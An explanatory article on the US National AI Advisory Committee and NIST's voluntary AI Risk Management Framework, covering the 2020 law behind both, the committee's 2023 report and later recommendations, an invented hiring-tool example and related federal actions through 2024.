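# The US National AI Advisory Committee and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

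## How one law created the committee and the framework, 2020 to early 2023

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the US President on artificial intelligence (AI). The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide that companies and public bodies can use to find and handle the risks of the AI systems they build or buy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards, published the framework in January 2023. Both the committee and the framework come from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. From May 2023, the committee pressed the White House to get the framework more widely used and to fund NIST's work on AI. The committee can only advise and the framework is voluntary, so any effect they have depends on the President, Congress, agencies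 and companies choosing to act.

### The act

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act as one division of the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2021. President Trump vetoed the bill on 23 December 2020, after objecting repeatedly to a directive to rename military bases named after Confederate leaders, as Defense Daily reported in *Congress Overrides Trump's Veto Of The FY '21 NDAA*. Five days later, the House voted 322 to 87 to override the veto. The bill became law on 1 January 2021, when the Senate did the same by 81 votes to 13, according to the Congressional Record, *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021). AI played no visible part in the Senate's closing debate, where James Inhofe and Jack Reed, the two senators who led on the bill, spoke about cybersecurity, China and the troops.

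The act's main provisions are now in the United States Code, in the chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). Congress told the President to run a ten-year initiative to keep the country's lead in AI research, lead the world in "trustworthy" AI, prepare the workforce, and coordinate the research of civilian, military and intelligence agencies. A new White House office, the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO), would support the initiative, and an interagency committee of officials would write its strategic plan.

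Section 5104 directed the Commerce Secretary to set up NAIAC. Congress gave the committee 13 topics, including American competitiveness, progress toward artificial general intelligence, workers displaced by technology, and accountability when AI systems break existing laws. Congress also called for a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement, whose topics included facial recognition. The committee's first report was due within a year of enactment, and later reports were due at least every three years.

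Section 5301 gave NIST's director two years to work with other public and private organizations on what Congress called "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The United States Code required NIST to supply common definitions for properties such as safety, explainability and fairness, along with methods for building trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. Congress also asked for case studies and barred NIST from requiring specific technology products. It authorized $64 million for all of NIST's work under the section in fiscal year 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million for 2025. Spending the authorized money requires a separate appropriation, so the committee still had reason to include funding for NIST among its first proposals in 2023.

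NAIAC's first report and NIST's framework were both late. The report was due on 1 January 2022, when the committee had no members, and it appeared in May 2023. NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023, 25 days after its two-year deadline.

### The committee

NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* of September 2021, the committee's first, sets out NAIAC's working rules. The Commerce Secretary appoints the members and picks the chair. Members serve three-year terms without pay, though they can claim travel expenses. The act doesn't specify the committee's size, but the charter sets a minimum of nine members.

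In April 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce named 27 people to the committee. Miriam Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, became chair, and James Manyika of Google became vice chair. Going by the employers on the department's list, 12 members worked for companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, IBM and Anthropic, seven worked for universities, and eight worked for nonprofits, a trade-union institute and a software industry association. Congress had also mentioned federal laboratories as a source of members, but nobody on the list worked for one. The committee had 26 members when it published its first report (NAIAC, 2023), and Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation was no longer among them.

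The committee first met on 4 May 2022, with a public webcast. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Vogel announced five working groups, with each member serving on two. People who registered to watch could submit questions, and NIST's *Public Questions and Comments Received During Online Registration* (2022) includes one from Rama Elluru of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group: "What does success look like for the Committee?" Elluru's colleague Yll Bajraktari sat on the committee. Later meetings were also open. NIST announced a two-day meeting for that October in a Federal Register notice, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2022), which said members would discuss how to turn their input into actionable recommendations.

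Under its charter, NAIAC functions "solely as an advisory body". It cannot issue rules, direct an agency or spend public money on its own proposals. The full committee must debate and adopt anything its subcommittees draft before it can go to the White House. NAIAC's reports to the President and Congress pass through the Commerce Secretary. The act requires the interagency committee to consider NAIAC's recommendations, but that duty does not extend to carrying them out or answering them.

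NIST also runs the committee that advises on NIST's work. The act assigned technical and administrative support for the committee to the NAIIO, but the charter assigned it to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Director's Office. An official from the laboratory calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda, attends throughout and may adjourn the meeting in the public interest. NIST first estimated the yearly cost at $300,000 and one and a half staff. Its renewed *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) put the yearly cost at $750,000 and two staff, and capped membership at 35.

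The same laboratory led the writing of the framework, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST's citation for the framework lists one author, Elham Tabassi (2023), whom NAIAC thanked by name in its first report. NIST has no vote on what the committee recommends, and many federal advisory panels depend on a host agency for staff. Still, NIST officials arrange NAIAC's meetings while NAIAC praises the framework and asks for more money for NIST, so its endorsement is weaker evidence of the framework's merit than an outside evaluation would be.

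### What AI RMF 1.0 contains

NIST developed the framework in public, through a request for information, three workshops, and comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The result, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is 42 pages long.

The framework defines an AI system as "an engineered or machine-based system" that can generate outputs for a given set of objectives, such as "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It adds that systems work with "varying levels of autonomy". Congress's definition in the act is narrower because it specifies that the objectives are "human-defined" and that the system perceives an environment, abstracts those perceptions into models and uses the models to formulate options. NAIAC adopted NIST's wording for its first report. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely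 an event is and how large its consequences would be.

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- Valid and reliable: objective evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its particular use, and it keeps performing under the expected conditions.
- Safe: under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it keeps out unauthorized users, and it withstands attacks and other unexpected events or recovers from them.
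- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, which they often need in order to seek redress.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached a decision, and why, in terms that mean something to the user.
- Privacy-enhanced: the design protects anonymity, confidentiality and control over personal data.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the organization deals with bias from society and institutions, from data and algorithms, and from human judgment. All three can arise without any intent to discriminate.

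NIST treats validity as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, because a system that does not do its job cannot be trustworthy, however private or secure it is. These characteristics can conflict. Techniques that protect privacy may reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. Measurement can reveal such a trade-off, but the organization has to decide how to resolve it, and NIST says that decision should be transparent and justifiable.

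The second half of the document, the "Core", divides the work into four functions. Together the functions have 19 categories, which are broad outcomes, and 72 subcategories, which are narrower ones.

| Function | What the organization does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, decides how much risk to carry | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Describes the system's purpose, setting and likely effects; decides whether to go further | 5 | 18 |
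| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, responds to them, monitors the system in use | 4 | 13 |

Govern applies across the other three functions. NIST expects most users to start with Govern, go on to Map and then to Measure or Manage, and repeat the cycle as the system and its setting change. The subcategories describe outcomes and leave the method open. Under MEASURE 2.11, for example, the organization evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, but it can choose which tests to use. NIST offers suggested actions in a separate online Playbook, which is also voluntary.

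Organizations can adapt the Core to their own circumstances by writing a profile. A use-case profile covers one application, and NIST's examples are hiring and fair housing. A cross-sectoral profile covers something many industries share, such as large language models or the purchase of AI. An organization can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then plan how to close the gaps between them. NIST prescribes no template for profiles.

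Congress had asked for case studies, but version 1.0 of the framework has none. NIST also did not evaluate whether the framework makes systems more trustworthy, leaving that to "future NIST activities". When NAIAC began recommending the framework in May 2023, the case for it therefore rested on the quality of the guidance and its reception, not on measured results. NIST planned a formal review by 2028, but it is already revising the text under the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to a notice on its web version of the *Executive Summary*.

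### What "voluntary" means

Section 5301 provides for no inspections, fines or certificates. An organization can ignore the framework, adopt all 72 subcategories or pick a few. NIST says that the Core is not a checklist. It also acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself create the incentives and accountability that good risk management needs. Those have to come from an organization's leadership or from outside it.

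The user also decides how much risk to accept. NIST defines "risk tolerance" as an organization's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. It says organizations should follow any limits already set by laws or professional rules. Elsewhere they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves, and NIST leaves the metrics for each characteristic, and their thresholds, to human judgment. NIST comes closest to a stopping rule for systems that present unacceptable risk, for instance where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. It says development and deployment of such a system should stop until the organization can manage the risk, but it sets no penalty for continuing.

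This flexibility lets one document serve a hospital, a bank and a small software firm. But an outsider who hears "we use the AI RMF" learns little about how safe or fair a system is. The framework also may not stay purely voluntary, because other authorities can attach consequences to it. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes state legislatures that direct AI developers and deployers toward frameworks such as NIST's.

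### An invented example: screening job applicants

Suppose a federal agency buys a tool that reads job applications and picks some applicants for interview. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, the tool selects 300 from group A (30%) and 180 from group B (18%). Group B's selection rate is 0.6 times group A's. At group A's rate, the tool would have selected another 120 people from group B.

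Under Govern, the agency should have identified the employment and civil rights laws that apply (GOVERN 1.1) and made senior leaders responsible for the decision to deploy (2.3) before the trial began. Because a vendor built the tool, the agency also needs a policy on third-party risks (6.1). If the contract doesn't let the agency see how the vendor tested for bias, the agency may be unable to explain its own result.

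Under Map, the agency writes down what the tool is for and where it will operate (MAP 1.1). The purpose might be to identify applicants who would do the job well or to cut applications to a manageable number, and a tool could do the second without doing the first. The agency also records its risk tolerance (MAP 1.5), decides who can overrule the tool (MAP 3.5), and estimates how likely and how serious each effect on applicants would be (MAP 5.1).

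The 0.6 ratio belongs under Measure, where the agency evaluates bias and documents the results (MEASURE 2.11). NIST wants test results to include measures of uncertainty. With 1,000 applicants per group, the gap is more than six standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. With only 50 per group, the same rates would mean 15 people against 9, a gap of about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The ratio also doesn't show what caused the gap. The tool may be penalizing something irrelevant that is more common in group B, or the groups may differ in a qualification the job requires. To distinguish between these, the agency has to check whether the tool's choices predict job performance (MEASURE 2.5). It should also give applicants a way to report problems and appeal (MEASURE 3.3).

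Then, under Manage, the agency decides whether to go ahead (MANAGE 1.1). NIST lists four responses to a high-priority risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it (1.3). The agency might have the vendor remove the feature that causes the gap and run the trial again, or it might return to human screening. It should also weigh workable alternatives without AI (2.1). That comparison could favor either option. If human recruiters had produced a ratio of 0.5, for example, the tool would be an improvement on that measure. If the agency does deploy the tool, it needs a plan for monitoring and appeals (4.1) and someone with the authority to switch it off (2.4).

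These steps set no minimum that 0.6 must meet. One agency might set its tolerance at 0.8 and reject the tool, while another might choose 0.5, document its reasons and use the same tool. Both could accurately say they had used the framework, although the second might still be breaking employment law. A hiring profile could include an agreed threshold, but someone would have to write the profile and agencies would have to adopt it.

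## The May 2023 report: a pilot in three agencies, purchasing rules and money for NIST

NAIAC's first report to the President, dated May 2023, contains 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions. Many have little to do with NIST, such as those on easing immigration for technical workers, improving labor-market data and forming an international coalition on AI for climate work. But the first action is to support "public and private adoption" of the AI RMF, and two later ones concern funding for NIST and promoting the framework abroad.

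The framework was three months old when the committee met to discuss its draft report on 25 April. The committee argued that NIST had consulted widely, that members of Congress, civil rights organizations, companies and foreign experts had received the framework well, and that California was already using it. Some outside support comes from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that had commented on two drafts. It wrote in *NIST Releases First Final Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) that the guidance would improve practice at most businesses, though it had reservations. The framework still lacked measured results, which a pilot could have started to supply.

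### The pilot and the people to run it

NAIAC wanted the White House to encourage all federal agencies to apply the framework at every stage of an AI system's life. Agencies could instead use "similar processes and policies that align with the AI RMF". The committee didn't say who would judge whether an agency's own process was similar enough, so an agency could have kept its existing rules and claimed they were aligned.

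The pilot was stricter, because the agencies in it would have to use the AI RMF itself. The committee proposed these steps:

1. The President signs an executive order directing at least three agencies to implement the framework.
2. Within one year, those agencies report on the difficulties, the benefits and the potential for wider use across government.
3. OMB, the NAIIO or another suitable body sets up an interagency process to review the results, determine how effective the framework is and look for ways to extend it.
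4. The reviewing body may also consider whether the approach needs changing as NIST releases new versions.

The committee didn't specify which agencies would take part, how to measure effectiveness, or when the review was due. If the three agencies had strong technical staff, they would probably find the framework easier to use than a typical agency would. An agency reporting on its own first year could describe what it did, but it couldn't show that anything had improved without a record of how its AI systems performed beforehand. The committee didn't ask for such a record in the pilot, although elsewhere in the report it told agencies to evaluate AI tools against a "status quo baseline".

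Executive orders also did not guarantee that agencies would act. NAIAC's appendix draws on a study by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and committee member Daniel Ho. A 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI, but 36 of 40 cabinet departments and independent regulators had published nothing. Under a 2020 order, agencies had to publish inventories of their AI uses, and 13 of 23 large agencies known to use AI had not done so. The committee blamed much of this on weak leadership, because an agency could give the job to junior staff who lacked the authority to make decisions.

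As a remedy, the committee recommended that each department have a senior official for AI. This official would have the staff and authority to decide whether a tool was appropriate at all and to oversee risk management, for which the committee cited the AI RMF as an example. A new Chief Responsible AI Officer in OMB or the NAIIO would sit above these officials and coordinate the agencies, drawing on both the AI RMF and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House science office had published in October 2022.

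The NAIIO was poorly equipped to review a pilot. It had lacked a director since August 2022, and for most of its existence it had the equivalent of three full-time employees, on loan from elsewhere. NAIAC asked for at least six, preferably permanent staff who understood AI governance and knew how to coordinate the executive branch.

### Training, contracts and grants

NAIAC proposed both help and pressure for companies. To help small businesses, which "might struggle to implement" the framework on their own, the administration would direct and fund NIST to teach them about it. The committee also wanted a task force of NIST, the Small Business Administration, the National Science Foundation and the General Services Administration to set up a jointly funded public-private body for small and medium-sized organizations. That body would test practical methods, train staff and publish everything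 free under open licenses. Industry would contribute money and expertise, but commercial considerations were not to guide the work.

NAIAC also wanted the administration to publicize and support the writing of profiles, which NIST had left to users. A profile could help a small firm more than general training would. For example, a good hiring profile would spare each company that sells hiring software most of the work of figuring out which of the 72 subcategories matter most in hiring and what evidence would satisfy each one.

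The pressure to adopt the framework would come through federal money. OMB could give agencies purchasing guidance so that contractors "have adopted the AI RMF or a similar framework". The committee also listed conditions on federal funding as an available tool, and suggested that deputy secretaries discuss adoption by "appropriate recipients of federal funds". It didn't define "appropriate", but universities, hospitals and state governments all receive federal grants, so a broad reading would have extended the framework well beyond the technology industry.

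Both of these measures are hard to reconcile with the word "voluntary". The Commerce Department's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), published that April, described the framework as "a voluntary process". Under a purchasing rule it would have remained voluntary in law, because a company could still decline and give up the contract. But the rule would be a mild incentive for a firm with few government customers and close to a legal requirement for one that depends on federal contracts. It could also affect firms further down the supply chain, because a contractor with a policy on third-party risks might well ask the same of its own suppliers.

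The benefit to the government is less clear. The vendor of the invented hiring tool could document its 0.6 ratio, accept the risk and still meet the condition, so the contract would have required the vendor to follow the process but let it decide how much risk to accept. An agency that wanted more would need to put a test or threshold into the contract, or cite a profile that contained one. NAIAC came closest to this in its separate advice on agency strategies, which said agencies should require vendors to substantiate their claims about AI.

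The committee did not say whether the purchasing rule should come before or after the training and the profiles, and the order also affects fairness. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a ten-person company needs roughly the same policies as a large one and has fewer people to write them. If agencies had introduced the rule before the training and the profiles existed, large contractors would have gained an advantage unrelated to the quality of their systems.

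### Promoting the framework abroad

NAIAC also wanted the administration to give NIST money to work with the State Department to "internationalize" the framework through official translations, workshops at multilateral institutions and technical help for foreign governments. NAIAC modeled this proposal on how NIST had promoted its earlier Cybersecurity Framework abroad.

The argument was partly commercial. The European Union was moving toward a binding AI Act, and its member states had agreed a common position on the bill in December 2022. The committee reasoned that if governments described AI risk in the same terms, regulators could cooperate more easily and American companies could more easily comply with foreign rules. That seems right, since a company that has already mapped and tested its systems has much of the material a regulator is likely to ask for. But shared vocabulary doesn't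 make the requirements the same, and a company that had set its own risk tolerance under the AI RMF would still have to meet any limits a foreign law imposed.

### The case for funding NIST

These plans would all add to NIST's workload, and NAIAC argued that the agency was already short of money. Congress had authorized more than $1 billion for fiscal year 2021 under the National AI Initiative Act, with larger sums to follow, but had not fully appropriated it. That amount also covered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. NIST's share was the $64 million in section 5301, roughly 6% of the total, so the total is a poor guide to the size of NIST's own shortfall.

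The committee asked for "adequate" funding and a "sufficient sustained budget", without saying how large that shortfall was or what sum would fix it. A footnote cited the act's authorization and the administration's budget request for 2023. The committee did give figures for other requests. It wanted at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department's civil rights work on AI, and at least $60 million over five years for an international research institute. A budget office can more easily set aside a request without a figure, and it is harder to tell later whether the government met it.

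NIST had also produced the framework in spite of the shortage, which someone skeptical of the request could hold against it. NAIAC's answer was that publication was only part of the job. It wanted money for four things:

- testbeds for benchmarking and evaluating AI systems;
- more participation in the development of standards;
- more technical staff, and more "sociotechnical" staff, who study how a technology works in its social, political and economic setting;
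- education about the framework for American businesses and researchers, and for foreign companies and friendly governments.

The committee called testbeds "a key piece to fulfilling the promise of the AI RMF". A testbed is a controlled setup in which evaluators can run different systems on the same tasks and data and score them the same way. Testbeds would help with the framework's Measure function, where each organization chooses its own tests. Suppose one vendor of hiring software reports a selection ratio of 0.85 between two groups and a competitor reports 0.75. The first tool looks fairer, but the difference may come from the applicants if each vendor tested on its own customers' applicants. Running both tools on the same applications could reverse the order. Without shared tests, outsiders can't compare the results even if every organization follows the Measure function faithfully.

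Jack Clark, a committee member and co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point in a personal statement in the report: "You can't manage what you can't measure." He described developers noticing an odd trait in a model, finding a way to measure it, and then using that measure to check every new version. NAIAC wanted NIST's research to produce repeatable tests of this sort, with standard reference data, that would not be "onerous to implement".

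Even with testbeds, a tool can do well on standard applications and badly in an agency whose applicants are different, which is one reason the committee wanted sociotechnical staff as well as engineers. Someone would also still have to decide which score is good enough. But a common test would make a threshold in a contract or a profile much easier to enforce, so the money for NIST was arguably more important to the purchasing proposal than the committee made explicit.

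### Objections from inside and outside the committee

The report gave the consensus of the full committee, but four of the 26 members thought it did not go far enough. In *Member Perspective*, a joint statement dated 24 April, Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) welcomed many of the recommendations as answers to immediate needs. Janet Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society, and Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the AI risk company Vera, had served in the working group on trustworthy AI. Their co-signers were Frank Pasquale, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, and Amanda Ballantyne, director of the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute.

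Their main complaint was that the committee had not based its work on a framework of rights such as the Blueprint, as they had urged. They called the report's references to it "insufficient". They wanted the country to put civil and human rights ahead of "corporate concerns". They argued that executive orders and agency programs could not do this alone, given the money, data, computing power and talent AI companies had amassed, and that Congress would have to legislate, starting with data privacy. They also asked for public-interest audits with ways to remedy harm, protection for workers whom algorithms hire, monitor and fire, and much more public debate, including about the disagreements among members.

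The Center for AI and Digital Policy (2023), a Washington nonprofit, had made a similar case in a letter to the committee on 3 March, signed by Marc Rotenberg, Merve Hickok and Wonki Min. It asked the committee to recommend laws to promote algorithmic transparency and limit bias, legislation to implement the Blueprint, implementation of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), OMB's overdue rules on agencies' use of AI, and the proposals in the center's own survey of national AI policies. Those proposals included an end to facial recognition for mass surveillance. The center also thought that transatlantic talks on AI focused too much on technical standards and should deal with legal values, which is close to the opposite of what NAIAC hoped for the AI RMF abroad.

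Neither the four members nor the center mentioned the framework. They disagreed with the committee about what should come first, and NAIAC's reasoning is a partial reply. The committee held that the AI RMF already treats risk as societal as well as technical, and that one flexible process could serve any industry and any use of AI. It noted that civil rights law already covers discrimination by algorithm and that the problem was enforcement, since the Justice Department's budget listed one attorney for its program on civil rights and AI. So it asked for money, technologists and possibly stronger powers to demand documents from companies. It also pressed for the OMB guidance that the center wanted.

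The two sides were closer on the Blueprint than the statement suggests. The "core beliefs" in the report's introduction cover safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice that a decision is automated, and recourse to a human, which are roughly the Blueprint's five principles. But the committee did not recommend that the government adopt them as policy or that Congress turn them into law. The critics had the stronger argument on this point, because a risk process in which the organization sets its own tolerance can't guarantee anybody a right. An applicant whom the hiring tool rejects unfairly gains nothing from the framework itself and has to rely on anti-discrimination law and on an agency with enough staff to enforce it.

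Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, spoke to the committee in person on 22 June. In *Remarks of Alexandra Givens before the National AI Advisory Committee* (2023), she praised its call for the government to lead by example, but said its report was stronger on the "how" (staff, money and process) than on the "what". She saw no conflict between the Blueprint and NIST's framework, since the Blueprint's values were "closely aligned" with NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI. She wanted the committee to endorse those values formally and to track how agencies carried out its advice.

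The Center for AI and Digital Policy also complained about procedure. It accused the committee of breaking the federal law on open advisory committees, and objected to NIST's plan to pay a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, to draft the committee's reports. NAIAC says its working groups developed the content, and the contract left approval with the committee. The center had also asked for a chance to comment on the draft. NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments* lists no written comments for the meeting of 25 April, but the final version followed within weeks, so the lack of comments is weak evidence that the public was content.

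Some of the criticism had an effect, or at least coincided with change. In April, the Commerce Secretary appointed the members of the overdue law enforcement subcommittee. Miriam Vogel said at a Brookings Institution panel that spring that the committee would meet more often (Government Technology, *National AI Committee*), and it held six meetings between June and October. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*, which announced the report on 22 June, included "Rights-Respecting AI" and "Procurement of AI Systems" among the new areas of work. Rich Press, a NIST spokesperson, told Nextgov that the President and the NAIIO, rather than the committee, would decide how to apply the report's 24 actions (*First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right*, 2023).

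## Rights, procurement and a safety institute, mid-2023 to the end of 2024

After the May 2023 report, the committee met almost every month and turned to shorter papers, most of which covered a single problem each. NIST's archive list, *NAIAC* (2025), includes 19 papers with formal recommendations from August 2023 to September 2024. Many have little to do with the framework, such as those on AI literacy and careers for older workers. Others addressed questions the May report had left open, starting with how much risk an agency may accept.

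### Civil rights as the limit on risk

*Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) came first, written by the four members who had dissented in May. They started from NIST's own text, which leaves risk tolerance to the user. A government that adopts the framework therefore has to set its own tolerance and decide which risks are unacceptable, and the four argued that civil rights should govern both decisions. They wrote that since the Civil Rights Act of 1866, these rights had been a core feature of national citizenship, and the federal government had a duty to protect them.

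This was a working-group paper. The committee discussed it on 12 September 2023, but under its disclaimer the opinions were not those of the full committee and the paper was not a recommendation. In October the full committee adopted formal advice under the same title. NAIAC's *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023) asked federal agencies to do three things:

1. Agencies whose work affects civil rights should set their risk tolerance under the AI RMF so that their use of AI does not violate those rights.
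2. Each agency should define what algorithmic discrimination looks like in its own field, with examples and advice for private companies.
3. Regulators that enforce civil rights laws should acquire the technical staff to investigate AI, perhaps in a specialized office like the Federal Trade Commission's Office of Technology.

The dissenters had won much of what they wanted. In May the committee had recommended a process in which each organization chose its own limit, and now it wanted the law to set that limit for agencies. The first recommendation opens with "AI cannot be used in ways that violate civil rights", but agencies may meet it by adopting "the best available technology" to minimize the risk of violations, and that technology could still discriminate. The committee partly dealt with this by adding that an agency might find even the best tool too risky and decide not to use AI.

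The invented hiring tool shows what the second step could add. As an example of what it wanted, the committee cited May 2023 guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination. That guidance discusses the "four-fifths" rule of thumb, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. The tool's ratio was 0.6, below that threshold. An agency that adopted 0.8 as its tolerance could no longer set it at 0.5 and proceed. But the rule of thumb doesn't settle whether a tool is legal, and the committee let each agency choose its own number.

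### Buying AI

The committee next turned to procurement. The government spent an estimated $3.3 billion on AI contracts in 2022, about 2.5 times as much as in 2017, and more than half of the AI it used came from commercial vendors. According to NAIAC's *AI's Procurement Challenge* (October 2023), contracting officers were poorly equipped to buy AI. Most had to work under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which dates from 1984. Many lacked expertise in AI, which made it hard to write requirements or spot a vendor's misleading claims. Misconceptions about the rules on talking to bidders, and the risk that a losing bidder would protest, also made buying AI harder.

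The committee asked every agency to make AI purchasing a priority and to include it in its plans for the next presidential transition, so that knowledge would not be lost when staff left. It also suggested optional practices, including "in-domain" evaluation, which tests a product on the agency's own task, and a surveillance plan for checking a contractor's performance throughout the contract.

By May 2024 the committee had decided that existing powers were not enough. NAIAC's *Provide Authority and Resources to Promote Responsible Procurement Innovation for AI* (2024) recommended giving at least three civilian agencies Other Transaction Authority, which lets an agency make agreements outside the FAR. In return, those agencies would have to develop good practices in a procurement lab with dedicated staff, document them and share them. OMB would assess the existing labs to help decide which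 agencies went first, and the committee suggested the Department of Veterans Affairs as a candidate. Congress had granted this authority to the 11 agencies that had it as of 2016, so the President probably could not have carried out the recommendation alone.

The evidence was mostly about speed. The Defense Department's Tradewind program, which uses the authority, typically awarded prototype agreements within 30 to 60 days. The Food and Drug Administration, with help from a Department of Homeland Security lab, awarded a software contract in 94 days, when such purchases usually take more than 180. Neither figure measures whether the agency got safer or fairer AI. The committee also acknowledged the risks that these agreements may be exempt from rules that protect taxpayers and that they are less transparent. It wanted the labs partly as a safeguard against those risks.

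Neither procurement paper mentions the AI RMF. The May 2023 report had looked to contractors' use of the framework, but the October paper advised agencies to test the product itself and keep checking it. That was arguably better advice, because testing the hiring tool on the agency's own applicants would have exposed the gap between the two groups before purchase. But as a result, the committee's most detailed work on purchasing did little to spread the framework.

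### The AI Safety Institute

In May 2023 the committee wanted testbeds and more staff for NIST. In October, NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) also called for a new body, an AI Lead Rapid Response Team, with the Commerce Department leading the sponsoring agencies. The team would catalog incidents, record vulnerabilities, test models and coordinate responses to threats, building on NIST's work on the AI RMF. NAIAC modeled the team on the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the Pentagon's research agency set up in the 1980s at an existing research center to deal with threats to the early internet.

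The White House chose a different structure, a US AI Safety Institute, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced around the time of the British AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Commerce Department placed it within NIST. An early staff member recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that the institute's main aim was to design and run the tests that AI companies had agreed to in voluntary commitments to the White House. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House official, became its director in February 2024.

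The committee responded in December with *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023). It saw a problem in how much of the government's AI strategy depended on methods the institute had yet to produce, some of them under tight deadlines. NIST was also forming a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits to help. The committee valued the consortium's volunteers but did not want them alone to lead sensitive or critical work. It wanted the institute to set the research agenda and do key parts of the research itself, with "hard funding" for full-time researchers, computing and support staff.

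The committee again did not name a sum, but for comparison it noted that Britain had announced an initial £100 million for its own institute and that the National Center for Atmospheric Research had a budget of about $100 million. Congress's spending law for fiscal year 2024 allowed up to $10 million for the American institute, less than a tenth of the British figure.

The committee also listed work the institute might take on. The institute could develop methods to help different kinds of organizations adopt and adapt the AI RMF, which would have helped the small firms the committee had worried about in May. It could also run an observatory to track advances in AI, explore "a 'safe harbor' or 'test bed'" where companies would share information and test practices for handling failures, and produce an "AI Auditing Framework".

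The committee barely explained some of these ideas. A safe harbor usually protects a company from a penalty if it meets certain conditions. A developer would be more willing to report that its hiring tool had discriminated if it knew the report could not be used in a lawsuit. But the committee didn't specify who would be protected, or from what. NIST is not a regulator, so it could not promise on its own that other agencies or injured applicants would not take action against the developer. The committee did not explain the auditing framework at all, so it is unclear whether auditors would check that a company had followed the AI RMF or that its system met some standard of performance. Auditing a system's performance would have gone well beyond the AI RMF.

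### What the committee meant by "AI safety"

The committee held two panels with 15 experts on 5 March 2024 and published its conclusions in May. NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) deliberately took a broad view, stating that "AI safety is expansive." It applied the term to both simple automated decision systems and the most advanced models. The risks it included ranged from present harms such as discrimination to the possibility that AI could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon.

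The committee's "AI safety" is much broader than "safe" in the AI RMF, which treats bias separately. It is closer to what NIST calls trustworthiness.

The committee took a broad view of safety, arguing that it depends on where and how people use a system. A language model can work as designed and still help a criminal write a phishing message. The committee also pointed to the Quebec Bridge collapse and the Chernobyl disaster, where organizations failed as well as machinery. It cited a survey in which 86% of evaluations of generative AI covered only what a system could do, not how people interact with it or how it affects society. The committee judged the evidence for catastrophic risks to be "largely speculative" at the time, but wanted the government to prepare for them.

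It therefore asked the institute to develop evaluation standards for all these kinds of risk, and asked the government to fund research through NIST, the National Science Foundation and other agencies. While the science developed, agencies could use the AI RMF's practices, which the committee named, along with impact assessments and real-world testing, among the known methods that "can and should be implemented".

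However, a broad mandate is a problem for a small institute, and the committee did not rank the risks. In practice, much of the institute's public work was on advanced models. Its draft guidelines of July 2024 dealt with the misuse of powerful models. In August it made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gave it access to major new models before and after release. The consortium was broader. It had more than 280 members by June 2024, according to NIST (2024), and one of its working groups dealt with risk management for generative AI.

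### What the government required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gives the AI RMF several jobs, mostly as a source for other documents:

- NIST had 270 days to produce "a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework" for generative AI.
- The Department of Homeland Security had to "incorporate as appropriate the AI Risk Management Framework" into safety guidelines for companies that run critical infrastructure.
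- OMB had to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. These would include, "where appropriate", practices "derived from" the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI RMF.
- The Commerce Department had to ensure that its work on international standards was "guided by principles set out in" the framework and in a national standards strategy.

The order's provision on critical infrastructure came closest to making the framework binding on companies. It gave officials 240 days after the guidelines were complete to coordinate steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof". Homeland Security published the guidelines in April 2024, so the deadline fell in late December, less than a month before President Trump revoked the order.

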